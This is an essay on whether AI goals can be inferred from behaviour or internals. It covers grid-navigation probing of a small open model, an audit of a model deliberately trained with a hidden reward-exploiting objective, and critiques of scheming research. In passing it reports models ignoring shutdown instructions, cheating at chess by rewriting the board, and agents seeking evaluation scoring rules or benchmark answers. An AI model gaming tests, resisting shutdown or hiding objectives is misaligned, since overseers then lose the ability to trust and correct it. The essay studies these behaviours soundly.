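Even an observer who knows an AI system's goal may be unable to predict what the system will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a system has correctly learned the effects of its actions in its training environment and always picks the action it expects to work best. They calculate what an observer can conclude about its choices in other environments.

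Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Suppose that there are five equally common kinds of patient, and that two of the five have good blood pressure. Of these two, one recovers with A and both recover with B. A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other three kinds of patient respond to A or B in that condition, so the system might expect anything. If it expects all three to recover only with A, or all three to recover only with B, the advantage of B over A is

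$$\frac{2+0}{5} - \frac{1+3}{5} = -0.4 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{2+3}{5} - \frac{1+0}{5} = 0.8$$

Both expectations fit everything the system has done so far, but in the first case it would prescribe A and in the second B.

Prediction works better when the new condition was already common in training. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients had good blood pressure, and 72 of those 90 would recover with B and 27 with A. B is then ahead by 45. The outcomes for the other ten patients are unknown, but they can reduce that lead by at most ten, so the system must choose B.

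All of this assumes that the observer knows what the system is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned its own notion of recovery. If that notion includes at least 90% of the recorded recoveries, the lower limit in the first example falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer doesn't know how the system's notion relates to the recorded recoveries, they can infer nothing about the choice from past behaviour. CoinRun's observers had roughly this problem before they moved the coin.

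However, these limits are worst cases, because they allow for every expectation that fits the data, even though training may make some far more likely than others. A prediction outside the limits can still be reasonable, but it needs further justification.

### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues looked for such reasons both in a language model's behaviour and in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, navigate square grids. The model had to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. Before each step, it got an updated text map with symbols for the walls, the goal and its own position.

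The model tried each of 300 grids ten times. The grids had sides of 7 to 15 cells and ranged from open spaces to mazes. A move counted as correct if it lay on a shortest path. On average, 97.3% of the model's moves were correct on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It made no wrong moves in open spaces, but a third of its moves in mazes were wrong.

To check for habits like CoinRun's "move right", the researchers rotated the grids, reflected them in two ways, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly changed the model's results. This is good evidence against a strong preference for one direction, because a model with such a preference would do worse when the goal moved to the other side.

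In other grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a door that blocked the way, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that were not on a shortest path, 75% went toward the key.

The 75% is weaker evidence of a strong attraction than it may seem, partly because there were few such moves. The model made the correct move 97.2% of the time in these grids, so only about 2% of all its moves were wrong and went toward the key. In an open space, about half of all random moves bring a player closer to any given square, so the 75% should be compared with roughly 50%, not zero.

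Another test avoided part of this problem by offering two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of about 100 runs, which is more than chance would explain if it otherwise had no preference between the routes. Its success rate was 71.4% when the key was there and 75.5% in the same grids without it, but with so few runs a 4-point difference could easily be chance.

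Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. A simpler explanation may be the instructions, which described at length how keys and doors work and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door. A model that gives this passage too much weight would move toward keys even if it had no lasting tendency to collect them. Repeating the test with a shorter explanation, or with an object that the instructions don't mention, would help distinguish the two explanations.

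### Reading a map from the activations

A wrong move may be sensible given an inaccurate internal map of the grid. To test this, Arghal and colleagues tried to decode the model's map using a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations. The probe took the activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason, along with the coordinates of one cell, and predicted what that cell contained. Repeating this for every cell gave a complete decoded map.

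The decoded maps were about 70% to 76% accurate. The probe usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions, on average less than two cells away even in the largest grids, but it often marked several neighbouring cells as the goal. It was worse at finding walls. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, was 39.1% accurate on grids with sides of 11 cells, compared with 75.7% for the main probe.

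The probe can achieve some of this accuracy without any information from the model. If the outer edge of every grid is wall, as in the examples in the prompt, then 40 of the 121 cells in an 11-by-11 grid are walls that the probe can identify from their coordinates alone. Accuracy on the positions of the model and the goal is better evidence, because those positions change from grid to grid.

The researchers then checked each move against both the real grid and the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map (an unweighted average across five grid sizes, with a range of 42.4% to 74.2%). Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

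The opposite case matters as much. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was usually right on the real grid: 86.6% of the time on the smallest grids and 61.1% on the largest. The reported percentages make it possible to work out roughly what happened to every 100 moves:

| Grid | Right on both | Right only on the real grid | Right only on the decoded map | Wrong on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
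| 7 by 7 | 89 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 by 15 | 66 | 13 | 13 | 8 |

If the model acted on the decoded map, hardly any of its moves should be right on the real grid but wrong on the map. On the large grids, there were as many of these moves as mistakes that the map explains, and on the small grids there were far more. The decoded map must therefore differ from whatever the model used to choose its moves.

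The researchers think that picking only the most likely cell for the goal loses information, because the model may represent the position only vaguely. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves. Part of that increase is automatic, because more candidates make more moves count as right. A wrong move can also fit a faulty map by chance, and comparing the moves with maps decoded from other runs would show how often that happens.

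Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward. At best, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Moves in a grid often repeat, so a decoder could beat random guessing just by learning common sequences. The improvement after reasoning isn't surprising, because by then the model has usually settled on its next move. The map was harder to decode after reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%.

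### Information that a model may not use

A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model does. Here, the activations at the end of the prompt may contain a rough copy of the map that the model never uses, because it can use the original map in the prompt each time it chooses a move.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether activations affect behaviour by changing them. They ran the model on two versions of a 7-by-7 grid that called for different moves because the goal or the model was in a different place. They then copied activations from one run into the other and checked whether the move changed. Replacing the activations in a single layer, one of the stages through which the model processes text, didn't change the move in any of 456 attempts. They tried three layers and several places in the text, including those the probe had read.

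Replacing the activations in all layers at once did change the move, but only when the activations were those for the map itself or for the token just before the answer. Neither result is strong evidence for the decoded map, because replacing everything the model has computed about the map is close to giving it a different map, and the activations for the token before the answer may already contain the chosen move.

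The map may still have an effect despite the failed attempts. Arghal and colleagues favour the explanation that several layers store the same information, so the others make up for a change in one. Still, they found information that an outsider could read, but no way to redirect the model by changing it.

The probes also don't show whether the model was pursuing the goal, because they decode only the goal's location. A model that had to avoid the square marked G would also need to represent its position. We know GPT-OSS-20B was heading for G from its behaviour and from the prompt, which told it to go there.

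### Searching for a planted objective

Methods for finding a model's goals are easier to judge when someone already knows what the goals are. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained an objective into a model. They taught it about errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that it had only read about. This is better evidence of a general objective than separately trained habits would be, much as a CoinRun agent that still finds the coin after it has been moved gives better evidence of pursuing coins.

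Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams used a method that separates activations into features people can interpret, along with unusual prompts and searches of the training data.

This is encouraging for work on internals, but the comparison doesn't show how much the internals contributed. The successful teams also had the training data, which contained texts about the errors the model exploited. The other group had only one team, which may have failed partly because of who was on it. A goal that a model picks up by accident may also leave fewer traces than one researchers planted with a set of documents.

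### Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

On one philosophical view, searching inside a model for its goal is a mistake from the start. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we attribute beliefs and goals to a system because doing so predicts its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. The description helps us to anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes, and we don't need to know anything about the bear's brain. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define a related view, interpretationism: a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it does. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) apply this approach to a chatbot in *What does ChatGPT want?*

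The best argument for this view is that we learn about one another's goals in the same way. If a colleague turns down better-paid jobs for years to stay near her children, we know a lot about what she wants, and a brain scan would add little. The view doesn't require a model to be conscious or even intelligent.

Two explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well until conditions change. Two clerks may both be honest, one because he values honesty and the other because the auditors are in the building. An interpretationist can reply that the clerks do behave differently, because the second clerk's behaviour includes what he would do after the auditors left. But an observer who has to decide today whether to trust the second clerk has seen only part of that behaviour, so Bellot's limits apply.

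### Goals as internal states

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore wants researchers to look inside AI systems. He describes goals as attitudes to propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. A system may believe that an earthquake has happened, or have an earthquake as its goal. Both states involve the same proposition but would lead to very different actions. Even a thermostat arguably has both kinds of state, since it registers that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for 70.

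Finding a concept in a model therefore isn't enough to identify its goals. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Chalmers's long-term aim is a log of a system's main beliefs and goals over time. The case of the two clerks is the strongest reason to want such a log, because a difference between them might be visible internally before it affects their behavior. By this standard, the grid experiment found something closer to a belief about where the goal was than to the goal itself.

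Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, answer that probes are too coarse for this job. Their example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. A lawyer may act on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. Belief and acceptance both guide action, so a probe trained to find statements that a model treats as true might not distinguish them. Philosophers tell them apart by noting that acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief varies with the evidence. To see that variation, researchers have to observe the system in many situations.

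Internal evidence can still be useful, but researchers have to know what a state does before they can call it a goal. In CoinRun, for example, the critic's estimates looked like a goal until the player ran through the wall.

### Doubts about attributing goals at all

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and doubt that the system has to contain a goal at all. A mouse might learn to look for something yellow and so reliably find cheese, without representing cheese. Langosco and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study of mice in which brain cells tracked progress through a task rather than any particular goal.

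In their own experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that systems can pursue the same goal in so many ways that the goal leaves no common trace inside them.

The experiment is weaker than the argument because it tested a few classifiers on raw weights, whereas most probes read the activations of a single model as it runs. Running examples from both tasks through the networks would probably have quickly shown which network was trained on which task. The point about yellow cheese is harder to answer, but researchers could address it by offering the mouse something yellow that isn't cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state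 their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) is about how researchers handle the evidence. It compares studies of "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Many researchers were convinced that the apes could form sentences. Then Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee called Nim, studied recordings of every session. He found that the trainers had unknowingly given Nim cues, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was mostly a repeated demand for an orange.

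Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming: striking anecdotes, missing control conditions and language that assumes intentions. In some studies, a model told both to solve problems and to shut itself down sometimes ignores the shutdown instruction. But a model might respond inconsistently to any two conflicting instructions, so Summerfield and colleagues propose also giving it equally conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If its responses are just as inconsistent, ignoring the shutdown instruction is not evidence of a goal to stay switched on.

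They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anybody. Many of the studies put a model into an invented story in which blackmail or sabotage is the obvious next step. Its behavior there may not reliably predict its behavior elsewhere.

This comparison is only partly reassuring about safety, because a model with access to real systems can do harm whatever the best description of its motives. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better evidence because they take the risk seriously. They also accept some of the findings, such as that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat at chess by rewriting the board position in 74% of games.

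### A lasting goal or a local one

Recent incidents are harder to dismiss as role-play. When OpenAI's agents misbehaved during a security evaluation in July 2026, METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

This could be a lasting goal. Training rewards models for high scores, so a model might learn to seek out the scoring rule in every task, as the player in the second game learned to collect keys. The goal could equally be limited to the evaluation. An agent with a hard task and a score to achieve has good reason to learn how the scoring works, and may have no such tendency when it books a flight. The behaviour fits both explanations, as did Claude Opus 4.6's when it identified BrowseComp and obtained the answers.

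Experiments like the moved coin could help to separate them. Researchers could give agents the full scoring rule at the start, leaving nothing to find out. If the agents then simply did the task, they had probably sought the rule as a means to a better score. Researchers could also give them ordinary work with no score, along with access to files about an unrelated grading system. Agents that kept going out of their way to read those files would resemble the player that collected useless keys, and the case for a lasting goal would be much stronger.
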